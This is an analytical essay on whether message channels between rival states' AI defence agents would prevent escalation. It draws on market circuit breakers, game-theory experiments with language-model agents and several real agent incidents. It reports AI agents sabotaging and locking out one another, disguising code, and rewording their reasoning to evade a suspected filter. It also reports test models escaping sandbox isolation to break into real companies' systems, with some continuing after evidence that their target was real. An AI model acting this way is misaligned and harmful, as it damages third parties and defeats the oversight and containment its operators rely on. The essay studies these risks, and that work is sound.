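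Limits on the agents themselves were effective against the price shocks. An agent that had lost 3 per cent of a full position had to stop trading but kept its holdings. In one test, the true value of the asset fell by 8 per cent. Without controls, 400 agents pushed the price 9.6 to 11.1 per cent below the new value. With the loss limit and a rapid halt, the price ended within 0.1 per cent of the new value. The cryptocurrency exchanges also had a loss limit, but they sold a trader's position when the trader reached it, which pushed prices down further. An agent that defends a network should stop at its authority limit, as the trading agents did at their loss limit, instead of using its last permitted action to disable the rival.

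These controls sometimes halted trading for no good reason. With Gemini agents, the rapid halt went off 2.4 times in a calm hour, or 1.5 times with a less sensitive setting. The rates for DeepSeek agents were 0.6 and 0.2. A false halt does little harm if it lasts five seconds. But if A's and B's agents had to wait 25 minutes for their officers to talk, as in the running example, 2.4 false halts an hour would keep them paused all the time. A breaker between rivals would need a much less sensitive trigger, or a way to end a false alarm within seconds, which is another use for a short list of messages.

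### How far the comparison goes

Most of the traders in these cases wanted to make money, not ruin the market, and the two booksellers would surely have preferred to sell a book. A pause suited nearly all of them, but a state that is winning a clash may want it to continue, or may strike as hard as possible before the threshold triggers a pause, much as China's traders rushed to act before theirs. A one-sided cap also works less well for A than for bordeebook, because B's agent might keep attacking after A's agent had reached its limit, whereas profnath's price stopped rising when bordeebook's did.

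The difference in motives also means that markets may understate how much an explanation helps. Traders care why somebody is selling, but they can protect themselves by offering a lower price. B's agent has to decide whether to cut the links to its own grid, and the right choice depends on whether it is seeing a search for an intruder or the start of an attack. In the running example it misread a single scan, whereas the worst market spirals came from rules that kept reacting after everyone could see the prices. The market cases are therefore good evidence that a channel can't fix bad response rules, but weaker evidence that it would fail to correct B's mistake.

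A and B also have no exchange that can stop both agents at once. A third state could do so only if both let it switch off their defences, and neither is likely to agree.

Much of the financial damage was reversible. The American exchanges cancelled the worst trades of May 2010. After the October 2025 crash, the cryptocurrency exchange Binance acknowledged "technical issues", paid customers about $283 million and promised $300 million more, according to Bloomberg Government's *Binance Raises Compensation for Customers Liquidated in Selloff* (2025). A could pay for the damage to B's machines, but payment could not undo the harm to a patient whose hospital lost its connection for hours. A circuit breaker for states would therefore have to act earlier than one for markets, although false alarms would harm states more than markets.

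Finally, an exchange has one clock and one record of every order, yet researchers with data accurate to the millisecond were still arguing about the causes of the 2010 crash years later. The duty officers in A and B would have minutes to work out what had happened, each with only their own side's logs. A's agent could honestly tell B's agent why it had begun the scan, but neither agent could easily explain how the scan had turned into a clash.

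## Whether language-model agents attack less when they can talk

The trading programs followed fixed rules, so a message could not have changed what they did unless the rules allowed for it. A language model can respond to an explanation that nobody planned for. In 2025 and 2026, several groups tested whether it does by having the same models play the same game with and without messages. Most found more cooperation when the agents could talk. It is less clear how much of the improvement came from the messages themselves.

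### A game of "attack" or "do nothing"

The experiment most like a clash between states is in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026). In each period, two agents independently choose "attack" or "do nothing", and the game ends as soon as either attacks. The payoffs rank the outcomes as in the earlier prisoner's dilemma, so an agent scores highest by attacking while its rival does nothing. A game lasts at most ten periods, but the agents don't know the limit.

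In one version, the agents can also post non-binding public messages. Chupilkin ran 20 games per model in each version. War broke out in 65 per cent of the games without messages and 42.5 per cent of the games with them.

| Model | Wars in silent games | Wars in games with messages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 19 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Gemini | 18 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 15 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
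| Sonnet | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| All | 52 of 80 | 34 of 80 |

When the agents could talk, the war rate fell by 5 percentage points for GPT-5, 40 for Gemini and 45 for GPT-5 Mini. The choice of model mattered more than whether the agents could talk, since Sonnet kept the peace even without talking and GPT-5 nearly always fought even when it could talk. But when Chupilkin added a third agent, 30 per cent of Sonnet's games ended in war.

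When the agents knew that there would be exactly ten periods, every game ended in war, whichever model was used. In the last period an agent has no future cooperation to lose, so both sides can expect an attack. Neither side then gains by holding back in the ninth period, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier period. Chupilkin did not test whether messages would have helped here. The result supports the earlier point that restraint can depend on expecting to meet again, so A's agent should not treat an incident as its last encounter with B's. A truce with an end time is less of a problem if both agents expect to deal with each other afterwards.

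When the agents could exchange messages, wars in which both attacked fell from 27 to 7, while wars in which only one attacked barely changed, rising from 25 to 27. One-sided attacks therefore made up 79 per cent of the wars with messages, compared with 48 per cent of the silent wars. Because this increase came mostly from the fall in mutual attacks, it is little evidence that talk lulled one side into holding while the other struck.

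Mutual first strikes may have fallen mostly because each agent attacked less often, though Chupilkin concludes that messages work especially well against such strikes. If two agents decide independently, halving each one's chance of attacking cuts the chance that both attack to a quarter of what it was. At the war rates in the table, independent choices would produce about 26 mutual attacks in the silent games and 12 in the games with messages, not far from the actual numbers.

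Holding was safer when agents could send messages. Leaving out Sonnet, rivals attacked 25 of the 41 agents that never attacked in the silent games (61 per cent), and 27 of the 79 that never attacked in the games with messages (34 per cent). The lower risk is still well above the 14 per cent at which striking became the better choice in the earlier stag hunt.

### Wars that began before anyone had read a message

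Chupilkin writes that messages go into a shared log that both agents can see in later periods, so neither agent has read anything from the other in period 1. Yet 51 of the 52 wars without messages and 33 of the 34 wars with messages began in that period. The version with messages had 18 fewer wars, and the whole difference came from period 1.

After the first period, there were few wars left for messages to prevent. Among the games that survived that period, one of the 29 without messages and one of the 47 with messages later ended in war. If the description is accurate, the whole improvement came before any agent had read a message from its rival.

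The agents may have attacked less because they expected to be able to talk later, which gave them more reason to keep the game going. The prompt may also have had an effect, because mentioning public messages could make the game look like an exercise in cooperation. Simply writing a message is a less likely cause, since the agents also filled in a message field in the silent games, where nobody else saw it. GPT-5 Mini often wrote, "I will do DO_NOTHING this period. Will you do the same?" Under the rules as described, the answer would have come after both agents had acted.

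One exchange in the paper, however, suggests that the agents could read messages before acting, which would resolve the puzzle. After one GPT-5 agent proposed cooperation, the other gave what Chupilkin calls a "blunt response", saying that it was attacking now. This may have been a reply within the same period, but the two agents may instead have written their messages at the same time. The paper alone doesn't show which happened, because it prints only the prompt for the silent game. Chupilkin promises to release the code before publication.

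Researchers could test whether the messages themselves affect behavior by telling agents that they have a channel but never delivering what they send. *SwarmSafe-Delta* (2026) uses this kind of control with teams of agents that work together. It compares real messages with placebo messages in the same format and with messages that never reach the other agents. On tasks where an agent could follow the rules without help but would not necessarily choose to, real messages in teams of four raised the rate of rule violations by 16.4 percentage points compared with the placebo and by 20.3 points compared with undelivered messages. The content of the messages therefore increased violations on these tasks.

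Teammates have more reason than rivals to follow each other's suggestions, so the size of this effect may not carry over to A and B. The method would still be useful to them, because if just expecting talks makes an agent attack less, A could get some of the benefit by changing a few lines in its own agent's instructions. A would not need a link to B and would avoid the risks of one.

### Steadier play is not the same as peace

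*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) avoids the timing problem because each agent writes one short sentence and reads the other's before either acts. The experiment used four small open models (Qwen, Granite, Gemma and Falcon) in 19,200 pairs, each of which played ten rounds.

The agents chose between two actions, A and B. In all four games, which included the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, both agents earned more if both chose A than if both chose B. The researchers set each game in six stories, including one where the players were nations and one where they were close friends.

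The main measure, how often an agent changed its action from one round to the next, fell from 63.8 per cent without messages to 18.9 per cent with them. Steadier behaviour makes an agent easier to predict, but it does not necessarily mean fewer attacks. Two agents that attack each other in every round never change their actions, and a change can be an improvement if an agent stops attacking.

The agents mostly settled on the good action, A. Rounds in which both chose A became 26 to 30 percentage points more common, depending on the game. In the prisoner's dilemma, they rose from 42 to 72 per cent of rounds, while rounds in which both chose B fell from 25 to 8 per cent and rounds in which one agent exploited the other fell from 33 to 20 per cent.

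Much of this gain came from breaking the agents' habit of alternating between A and B regardless of what happened. Without messages, about 92 per cent of the Qwen agents and 83 per cent of the Granite agents switched at every opportunity, whereas an agent that tossed a coin would switch half the time. They mostly alternated even in a game called Harmony, where A is the better choice whatever the other agent does. Lorè and colleagues think the pattern is consistent with a tendency to avoid repeating the last answer. This part of the gain is therefore not evidence that messages would calm two rivals that fear each other.

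Gemma and Falcon had this habit to a lesser degree, and messages reduced their switching by only 14.5 and 8.3 points. In the stag hunt, where a reassuring message should be especially useful, both already chose A about nine times in ten without messages, and messages made no clear difference.

The content of the messages mattered for some models but not for others. In a follow-up experiment, irrelevant sentences such as "The sky is blue" replaced the other agent's message. This irrelevant text reduced Falcon's calculated likelihood of switching about as much as a real message did. For Qwen, the real message reduced expected switching by 12.9 points and the irrelevant text by 7.4. Part of a channel's effect may therefore come from adding text to the prompt, regardless of its content.

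Messages usually made play steadier, but not always. The researchers compared play with and without messages in 96 combinations of model, game and story. Play became clearly steadier in 71 and clearly less steady in five. Three of those five involved Gemma and two involved Falcon, and in all five the other player was a friend or a colleague. When the players were nations, play became steadier in 13 of 16 combinations and clearly less steady in none.

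That is mildly reassuring for A and B. It also means that the story around a channel can reverse the channel's effect, and the people who write an agent's instructions choose that story. The prompt also told the agents not to reveal their actions or strategy in their messages, so the experiment tested general expressions of intent and provides little evidence about a specific notice such as "we are stopping".

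### When messages help and when they hurt

Some of the largest gains came in games where the agents wanted to avoid a collision but didn't know what the others would do. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) let four agents broadcast a single word before a stag hunt, and cooperation rose from 0 to 96.7 per cent. This result supports the earlier argument that one short message can settle a stag hunt.

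Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026), in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, studied a harder problem. Two agents bought materials from a shared stock for their own private projects, and if their combined orders exceeded the stock, neither earned anything that round. When their interests conflicted strongly, the agents avoided over-ordering in 21.8 per cent of rounds if they were silent and 69.5 per cent if they could talk. Even when their best plans were fully compatible, talking raised the figure from 61.5 to 91.2 per cent, because several good plans existed and the agents had to pick ones that fitted together.

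This resembles the useful part of a conversation between A's and B's agents, in which each learns what the other is trying to do. But the agents in the experiment could exchange up to ten messages before each decision, while B's agent has four seconds before it cuts the links. Even with those messages, the agents in the experiment clashed in about three rounds out of ten under strong conflict.

*Playing Against the Machine* (2026) describes communication as one of the strongest aids to cooperation in experiments with human players. In *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (2025), communication helped both people and language-model agents. The agents gained more, partly because people already coordinated well without it, but still did worse than people.

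In *When Numbers Start Talking*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2026) report the clearest case in which talk reduced cooperation. They gave copies of GPT-4o either a cooperative or a selfish personality and did not tell them which kind the other agent had. In a one-round stag hunt between a cooperative and a selfish agent, cooperation was visibly lower when the two could talk in English than when they were silent. Perhaps the conversation let the cooperative agent recognise a selfish partner and protect itself. If so, talking conveyed accurate information and still made the outcome worse. In the game Snowdrift, where an agent does best to give way if the other won't, messages made no noticeable difference.

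Some of the agents could send only ten numbers, with no agreed meaning, and this also reduced cooperation in the same stag hunt. The result is a reason not to leave agents to invent a code during a clash, though it doesn't count against a fixed list of status messages with agreed meanings.

The effect of talking may also depend on who can see the messages. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026) had five agents play a game where each could keep its tokens or put some into a shared fund that benefited everyone. On average, agents contributed something 59 per cent of the time without messages, 92 per cent with public messages and 70 per cent with private messages only. Gemini contributed less often with private messages only (31.5 per cent) than without messages (55.5 per cent).

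The Gemini result is weaker than it looks, because the silent rate may be too unstable to serve as a baseline. Gemini contributed 96 per cent of the time in another set of silent games with the same basic design, and Seyedin and colleagues ran only five trials of each setup. The distinction between public and private messages also matters less with only two agents, since a private message leaves nobody out. It would matter if a third state joined the channel and two of the three could make a deal against the other.

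*Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a conquest game in which four players with secret aims fight over a map and can hold private talks. In one game, a player allied itself with two others and then persuaded one of them to attack the other. An agent barred from talks won 12.3 per cent of its games, compared with 22.2 per cent for agents that could negotiate. A state that stays silent while its rivals all talk to one another could therefore be at a disadvantage. But these figures measure wins, so they do not establish that the players fought less when they talked.

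Agents can use a channel to threaten as well as to reassure. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), where three models played the leaders of opposing states in a nuclear crisis, threats provoked a stronger response more often than they produced compliance. An agent may also promise peace and then attack. In *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (2026), some agents stopped cooperating after such a betrayal, while others kept trying to cooperate, which rewarded the agent that had betrayed them.

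### What the games leave out

None of these experiments puts real time pressure on the agents, because the game waits as long as a model needs to answer. O'Neill and colleagues even stop the conquest game while two players negotiate. In a real incident, the scan continues while B's agent reads a message.

The nearest substitute for a real-time test is one with a simulated clock. In *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays* (Nishimoto, Asatani and Sakata, 2026), two agents played a prisoner's dilemma for 60 simulated seconds. When an agent changed its action, the change took effect and became visible after a delay. Agents cooperated most with no delay. Cooperation fell sharply with a delay of 5 or 10 seconds, then partly recovered at 15 or 20.

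A moderate delay gave the agents a reason to exploit each other, because retaliation came late. One agent saw no immediate response to its first hostile move, took this as a sign of patience, and acted against its rival again. Longer delays gave the agents a stronger reason, but each round of attack and retaliation took longer, so fewer fitted into the game. The agents could not send messages, so the experiment does not show whether a quick warning would have helped. It also covers only ten trials for each delay and one artificial personality. Still, it suggests that a lag of a few seconds could make a clash worse even when neither agent starts out hostile.

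The experiments also leave out accidents. In Chupilkin's game, an agent attacks by choosing the word "attack", so its rival has nothing to misread. Players can only announce what they intend to do, whereas A's agent could send a message explaining the scan. The experiments may therefore understate the value of a status message, because they don't include the kind of misunderstanding it is meant to correct. Anthropic's Claude copies, which mistook one another's work for sabotage, come closer to that situation.

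These experiments also rarely include hidden capabilities. Players usually know the payoffs and what each side can do, whereas Fearon's main explanation for war depends on states concealing their strength. Yao and colleagues hide each agent's projects, and the conquest game hides distant troops and aims. But agents in Yao and colleagues' experiment cannot attack each other, and the conquest game's researchers report how barring one agent from talks changed its chance of winning, rather than how much fighting took place. A better test for A and B would run in real time, give each agent some secret means of attack, let harmless faults occasionally look like attacks, and compare the number of strikes with and without a channel between the agents.

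## What happens when agents clash inside computer networks

Anthropic's experiment with three copies of Claude is closer to a real incident than the games were. The agents worked in real time on functioning computer systems. They clashed over a job they had to do, rather than choosing between "attack" and "do nothing".

### Three agents and one server

Anthropic modelled the experiment on behaviour it had seen in actual use. Each of the three agents had its own virtual machine (a simulated computer), and a fourth machine held the Python program that each agent was told to rewrite in a different language. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes with each model it tested.

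All the models soon suspected deliberate obstruction, and their sabotage grew more aggressive. Some agents left programs running that repeatedly shut down competing work, and some disguised their code as another agent's. The suspicion was mistaken at first but soon became correct, because an agent that finds a hidden program built to destroy its work really is under attack. An explanation therefore becomes less useful as the fight goes on. Saying "we have conflicting orders" might clear everything up at the start, but an hour later the sender must also explain the sabotage.

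Anthropic sorted the endings into four kinds:

- Force: one agent locks the others out.
- Passivity: all but one of the agents give up.
- Truce: all the agents agree on a way to end the conflict, such as standing down.
- Not settled: the agents are still in conflict when the time runs out.

Most episodes with the oldest models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or never settled. Force decided 61 per cent of episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and 60 per cent with Opus 4.6, according to a summary by Hyrax. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98 per cent of its episodes, or about 118 of 120.

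The agents made peace by leaving notes in files on the shared machine or in the short comments that programmers attach to a change. They apologised, removed their sabotage and asked for a human to intervene. One Opus 4.8 agent admitted, "I behaved badly with the cloaked daemon", meaning a background process it had disguised. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents held a tournament to decide who would own the program.

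These truces are good evidence that an explanation can end a fight between agents that have misread each other. We can't easily tell how much the notes contributed, because the agents could leave them in every episode Anthropic ran. The oldest models could leave notes too, but mostly kept fighting. Anthropic attributes this to their repeated failure to consider what the other agents were trying to do. In Chupilkin's war game, too, the choice of model mattered more than whether the agents could talk.

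The 98 per cent figure also leaves out the damage done before the truce. Anthropic reports that Mythos-class models often locked the others out before they resolved the conflict, and that in some episodes one agent won by force, reversed the lockouts and then agreed to a truce. A Mythos Preview agent considering a lockout called it "potentially harmful to real colleagues" but weighed this against an endless fight that would make the server unusable. An agent can reopen a colleague's account, but for A and B the equivalent of a lockout is the strike that disconnects the hospital. A state that had just disabled its rival's defences might also prefer to keep its advantage. The loser might be unable to object, just as an agent locked out of the server can no longer leave a note there, which is another reason to give any channel its own route.

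The truces also came too slowly to help in a fast incident. The Opus 4.8 and Mythos episodes mostly took up to two hours to settle.

The agents were also copies of one model, and copies think alike. In another of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents chose the same name for their working version of a project. An agent that wants to propose fair terms to its own copy can ask what it would accept itself. A's agent could not use itself as a guide to B's. Similarity can also do harm. When Anthropic had copies play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which they could exchange messages, they settled on the same strategy and all betrayed one another at the same time.

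Anthropic staged the conflict over the server, but a similar one arose by accident. The system card for Mythos 5 describes a faulty set-up in which many agents killed others that shared their computing resources, and tried to avoid being killed themselves. Some wrongly blamed the killings on a safety filter that they thought was scanning their reasoning for certain words, and changed their vocabulary to get past it. If these agents had offered peace, they would have offered it to the wrong party.

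A and B would learn more from an experiment in which agents from different developers work for principals with opposed interests. SIPRI recommends neutral environments for such tests and notes that no framework currently requires or enables AI companies to test their agents against one another.

### A tournament with nothing to negotiate

Machines have fought inside a network before without a channel for negotiation. On 4 August 2016, DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge in Las Vegas. DARPA calls it the world's first all-machine hacking tournament. More than 100 teams had entered and seven reached the final. Their systems searched for flaws in software, used them to attack one another and patched their own copies, on a network with no connection to the outside world. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Cyber Grand Challenge* puts the prizes at nearly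 $4 million. The winning system, Mayhem, became the first machine invited to the human tournament at the DEF CON hacker convention (DARPA, 2016), where it finished last.

Brumley (2018), whose company built Mayhem, describes a contest of fully autonomous offence and defence among seven systems. The contest did not escalate out of control. For each system, the other six were known opponents, so there were no friendly probes to misclassify as attacks. The sealed network contained the damage, and a system lost points if its own repairs made its programs slow or unavailable. A truce among all seven would have been pointless because a system could move up the ranking only if another moved down. Two systems might still have gained from a secret pact against the other five.

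A and B have more to negotiate over, since both want the grid and the hospital to keep working. But their agents don't operate in a sealed network, and they lose no points for cutting off their own side's services.

### What defence agents do in 2026

Companies now use agents on live networks to do much of what Mayhem did on the sealed one. IEEE Computer Society's *Artificial Intelligence Is Empowering Cyberdefense* (2026) describes security teams, including those at Microsoft and CrowdStrike, that use groups of agents to detect, isolate and patch threats in hours instead of days.

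In July 2026, an AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to the company's unusually open *Security incident disclosure* (2026), language models sorted its security alerts, and the pattern among them revealed the break-in. Hugging Face then used AI agents to go through more than 17,000 recorded events, reconstruct the attack and identify the credentials (passwords and access keys) involved. This took hours instead of the usual days.

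The company first tried commercial models for this analysis, but their safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't tell whether a request came from an attacker or from a defender studying an attack. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open model it could run on its own machines. A state that relied on an outside company's model could have the same problem during a clash, and its agent might refuse to read the evidence it needed.

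Security writers disagree about how much freedom these agents should have. Aubley (2026), in *Autonomous AI Defense*, wants companies to take their defensive AI "off the leash" so that it can detect and fix problems at machine speed. Microsoft's *Autonomous AI Cyberattacks*, a design for customers of its own cloud service, also relies on agents but emphasises that they should be "governed". Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who stopped the WannaCry worm in 2017, argues instead in *Machine Speed is a lie* (written as MalwareTech, 2026) that preventive defences can stop even the fastest attacks without AI. He points out that attacks have spread by themselves since at least 1988.

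If Hutchins is right, B could protect its grid without giving its agent broad powers to strike back. OpenAI partly agrees. In its technical report on the Hugging Face break-in, it says that strict limits on access, separation between parts of a network and strong authentication are as vital as ever. But it wants defenders to use more AI too, because groups of agents can find a small mistake in an otherwise sound system and exploit it quickly.

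SIPRI describes how agents on both sides could escalate a conflict. Suppose two states deploy agents that learn from results. The attacking agent learns that more complex and aggressive attacks get it further into the target network. The defending agent learns that active defence, which may include striking back, works better than simply blocking intrusions. As each agent becomes more aggressive, aggression becomes more rewarding for the other. SIPRI thinks this could end in cyberattacks with real-world consequences unless people supervise the agents and have procedures to limit escalation.

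This scenario is hypothetical, but Anthropic's agents went through something like it within a single episode. The scenario also depends on what counts as success. If B scored its agent only on the security of B's network, the agent could learn that disabling A's machines was an efficient defence. B could discourage this, without A's agreement, by penalising any damage outside its own network. A message would do much less, because it would reach an agent that had already learned that aggression works.

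The spiral is also less likely because defence agents, as publicly described, work mostly inside the defender's own network. When a defence agent isolates a machine or repairs a flaw, the attacker's agent has nothing to retaliate against, unless it mistakes a cut link for an attack, as A's agent does in the running example.

### A week to find the owner

OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that its own models had broken into Hugging Face during an internal test of their hacking ability. The models were supposed to solve the test problems inside an isolated system, but they found a way onto the internet and looked for the answers at Hugging Face. The table, based mostly on OpenAI's technical report, shows what each company knew.

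| July 2026 | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 11–13 | An unknown agent enters its systems over a weekend and remains until Monday | Doesn't know that its models are responsible |
| 16 | Announces the break-in, which it has reported to the police | Has not connected its tests with the break-in |
| 17 | Hears from OpenAI | Asks, as a customer, whether the break-in affected its data |
| 19 | Still investigating | Receives an alert about its own test systems, with no apparent link to the break-in |
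| 20 | Confirms that it has already replaced two of the credentials | Finds Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored, and gets in touch |

On 17 July OpenAI was in contact with the victim, but neither knew that the intruder was OpenAI's. A direct channel between their security agents could only have carried the same innocent question, because as far as OpenAI knew, it had done nothing and had no misunderstanding to clear up.

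The companies identified the owner by comparing evidence. Both investigations had found the credentials, the same OpenAI server name and the same account on an outside service. Each company had part of the evidence for a week, so a routine exchange of such technical traces might have identified the owner sooner. Rival states would find this harder, because a list of traces also reveals how much the defender has detected.

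OpenAI's delay was short compared with another case. Anthropic assessed four incidents in which Claude models entered real companies' systems during tests, after a set-up mistake had left the models connected to the internet. One took place in January 2026, but Anthropic missed it in its first search of about 141,000 records and found it only in August. If the victim had asked about it during those seven months, Anthropic would have honestly but wrongly denied it.

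The break-in at Hugging Face was also easy to misread. SANS, a security training organisation, reports that the intruding agents left test code all over the network. The defenders couldn't tell it from real rootkits, programs that hide an intruder's presence, and rebuilt about a third of the company's infrastructure. If OpenAI had identified the code during the attack, they might have rebuilt less, but only if they trusted an intruder's description of its own software. Once Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, knew who was responsible, he said the company strongly believed that OpenAI had "no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

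Between rival states, the same facts could have led to a worse outcome. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, argues that a Chinese company's model in the same role would have caused "an international crisis". According to Hugging Face's timeline, which Schneier quotes, the agents worked from an outside party's machine that they had taken over. While stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from that machine. This was a sensible step between companies, but if the machine had belonged to a third state's government, that government's defence agent might have mistaken Hugging Face for the attacker.

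All of these incidents were slower than the running example. The recorded actions at Hugging Face span more than four days, and the Claude test runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours of active work. Zero Hunt's *AI Agent Post-Exploitation Is Real* describes an intrusion in May 2026, apparently led by an AI agent, that took under an hour. There is no public record yet of two states' agents attacking each other within half a minute. But even a slow attack can move faster than defenders respond if it begins on a Saturday. After the break-in, Hugging Face changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

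### Talking to an intruder nobody can name

To negotiate, an agent has to know whom to contact. Exchanges can identify their traders, and players in a war game know their rival, but a defence agent often sees only the last machine that the traffic passed through. Attackers can also leave false clues. Malware disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea, and its makers had planted traces that pointed to North Korean hackers. In 2020, the United States charged Russian military officers with the attack. An agent that opened talks with the apparent attacker within seconds would have contacted the wrong state.

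A simple calculation shows how sure B's agent should be before it acts against a suspect. Suppose an attack would do 10 units of damage. Cutting B's own links stops the attack whoever is behind it but does 2 units of harm through lost service, for a net benefit of 8. A strike on A's machines prevents all 10 units of damage if A is the attacker. If A is innocent, the strike prevents none of it and starts a clash that does another 30.

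If *p* is the chance that A is the attacker, a strike is worth 10*p* − 30(1 − *p*), or 40*p* − 30. It beats cutting the links only when *p* is above 0.95, and then by at most 2 units. The figures are illustrative, but identifying an attacker with 95 per cent confidence often takes months. B's agent can therefore defend B well without deciding who the attacker is, as long as it acts only on B's own machines.

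Some attackers have no reason to accept a truce, even if the defender can reach them. In 2017, WannaCry spread by itself between computers, locked people's files and demanded payment. Before infecting a machine, it tried to contact an unregistered web address, and it stopped if it received an answer. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins registered the address to track the worm and found that this halted its spread. Although anyone could have stopped WannaCry this way, it had no means of negotiating. The United States publicly blamed North Korea seven months later.

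Other criminals are happy to negotiate, because that is how they collect a ransom. They could exploit a defence agent that had the authority to offer terms, and each payment would make further attacks more attractive. *AI Agents Are Accelerating Cyberattacks. Is Your Defense Ready?* (Vakulov, 2026) describes autonomous agents that chain weaknesses together, steal credentials and escalate attacks. OpenAI expects hostile groups to deliberately build teams of such agents that are more sophisticated than the ones that entered Hugging Face. B should assume that some intruders will never keep a promise.

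Still, a defender can sometimes communicate with an intruder it can't identify. B could leave a notice inside its own network, where any intruding agent would read it, much as Anthropic's agents left notes on the server they shared. The notice might explain that the network is real and serves hospitals, and that nobody has authorised a test there. It would be useless against a criminal, but it might stop an agent that had entered by mistake.

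Anthropic's assessment gives this idea some support. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company because the company shared a name with the fictional target of an exercise. When researchers replayed parts of the incident and added clues that the attack was unauthorised, the model went ahead much less often. An unreleased Claude model stopped by itself once it realised that its target was real, though in most replays it continued. Mythos 5 was harder to persuade. It repeatedly described the internet as a simulation. Clearer signs that it was real made the model more willing to admit possible harm but didn't meaningfully change what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

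In these replays the researchers edited the evidence that the model saw, but an agent that received a notice from its target might dismiss it as part of the exercise. SANS also recommends filling a network with fake credentials and dummy systems, because agents can't easily tell them from real ones. This defence could clash with the use of notices, since an agent that had already run into several fakes would have a reason to disbelieve a notice too.

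The difficulty of identifying an attacker matters much less when a party wants the other side to know who it is. If A's agent sent a signed notice, B's agent wouldn't have to trace the scan. But if B's agent asked about other hostile traffic and A's agent answered "not ours", A might be lying, or might be as unaware as OpenAI was on 17 July. The list of status messages should therefore let an agent claim an action but probably not deny one.

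The intruder on A's ministry server could also send probes to B from there, perhaps hoping to set the two states against each other. Those probes would come from A's address without A's signature. B's agent couldn't tell whether A had sent them secretly or an outsider had. In either case, it could cut its own links and leave A's machines alone.

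## Whether an agent can believe what its rival's agent says

B's agent can use a digital signature to verify that a notice came from A, but not that the notice is true. If A were about to attack the grid, its agent could just as easily sign the message "this is a search for an intruder". How useful a channel is therefore depends on when the receiver can learn anything from messages that are as easy to send when false as when true, and on whether language models do what they announce.

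### When cheap talk can inform

Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, a survey of the theory, argue that free messages can be useful but don't reliably lead to a good outcome. In their simplest example, a job applicant, Sally, knows whether her ability is high or low, and an employer has a demanding job and an easy one. If Sally would be unhappy in the job that doesn't suit her, she has no reason to lie, so the employer can find out her ability by asking. If the demanding job pays so well that she wants it either way, she will claim high ability even if hers is low, and the employer learns nothing by asking.

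Rivals often fall between these cases. The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that a sender who wants to exaggerate only a little can still pass on some information, as long as the messages are vague. Suppose B's agent has to decide how much scanning to tolerate and how many of its own machines to shut down as a precaution, and this depends on how serious the break-in at A's ministry is. Seriousness is measured from 0 to 100, and every value is equally likely. A wants B to think the break-in is 10 points worse than it is, but no more, because A relies on some of those machines. If B's agent believed exact numbers, A's agent would add 10. If B's agent subtracted 10 to correct for this, A's agent would add 20, and the numbers would soon be meaningless.

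Now suppose A's agent can send only "minor" or "serious". B's agent takes "minor" to mean 0 to 30 and "serious" to mean 30 to 100, and acts on the middle of the range, 15 or 65. If the true value is 20, A's agent would like B's agent to believe 30. But "serious" would make B's agent act on 65, which is further from 30 than 15 is, so A's agent does better by telling the truth. The boundary has to be at 30 because, when the true value is 30, A's agent would like B's agent to believe 40, which is halfway between 15 and 65, so it does equally well with either word.

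A sender that wants to exaggerate by 10 points can choose honestly among at most two messages. At 5 points, the limit is three, and at 25 or more, the sender can't convey anything. A short list of status messages therefore has an advantage besides security, since a rival with a mild reason to exaggerate may answer a crude question honestly but not a precise one.

Farrell and Rabin suggest two tests for messages about plans. The first is whether the sender would want the listener to believe the message only if it were true. The second is whether the sender would have a reason to do what it announced if the listener believed it. In the prisoner's dilemma, "we will hold" fails both tests. In the stag hunt between A's and B's agents, it fails the first but passes the second, because an agent that expects its rival to hold gets 4 by holding and 3 by striking.

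### What an attacker would say

The game theorist Robert Aumann based an objection on that failure in 1990. In the stag hunt, an agent that plans to strike gets 3 if its rival holds and 0 if its rival also strikes. It will therefore say "we will hold" to get its rival to hold, just as an agent that plans to hold would. Aumann concluded that neither side can learn from such an agreement what the other will do.

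The objection is decisive only if attackers send the message about as often as peaceful rivals do. Suppose A's agent puts the chance of a strike at 20 per cent, which is above the 1/7 at which striking becomes the better choice. A peaceful rival sends "we will hold" 95 per cent of the time, and faults account for the rest. If *s* is the chance that an attacker sends it, the chance of a strike after the message arrives is:

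0.2*s* / (0.2*s* + 0.8 × 0.95)

This is below 1/7 when 1.2*s* is less than 0.76, so *s* must be below about 63 per cent. If attackers always sent the message, receiving it would raise the estimate slightly, to 21 per cent, because attackers would send it more reliably than peaceful rivals. The limit on *s* falls quickly as the initial suspicion grows.

| Chance of a strike before the message | The message makes holding the better choice if attackers send it less than |
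|---|---|
| 15% | 90% of the time |
| 20% | 63% |
| 30% | 37% |
| 40% | 24% |

Backup systems would help here too. With those described earlier, A's agent should hold until it puts the chance of a strike at one half. Even if it first put the chance at 60 per cent, the message would reassure it as long as attackers sent that message less than 63 per cent of the time.

Once agents expect a message, its absence is alarming. If attackers send it 63 per cent of the time, silence raises the estimated chance of an attack from 20 to about 65 per cent. A peaceful agent whose link has failed would look like an attacker. A and B could reduce this danger by having their agents exchange a routine signal every second, so both would notice a dead link before a clash began.

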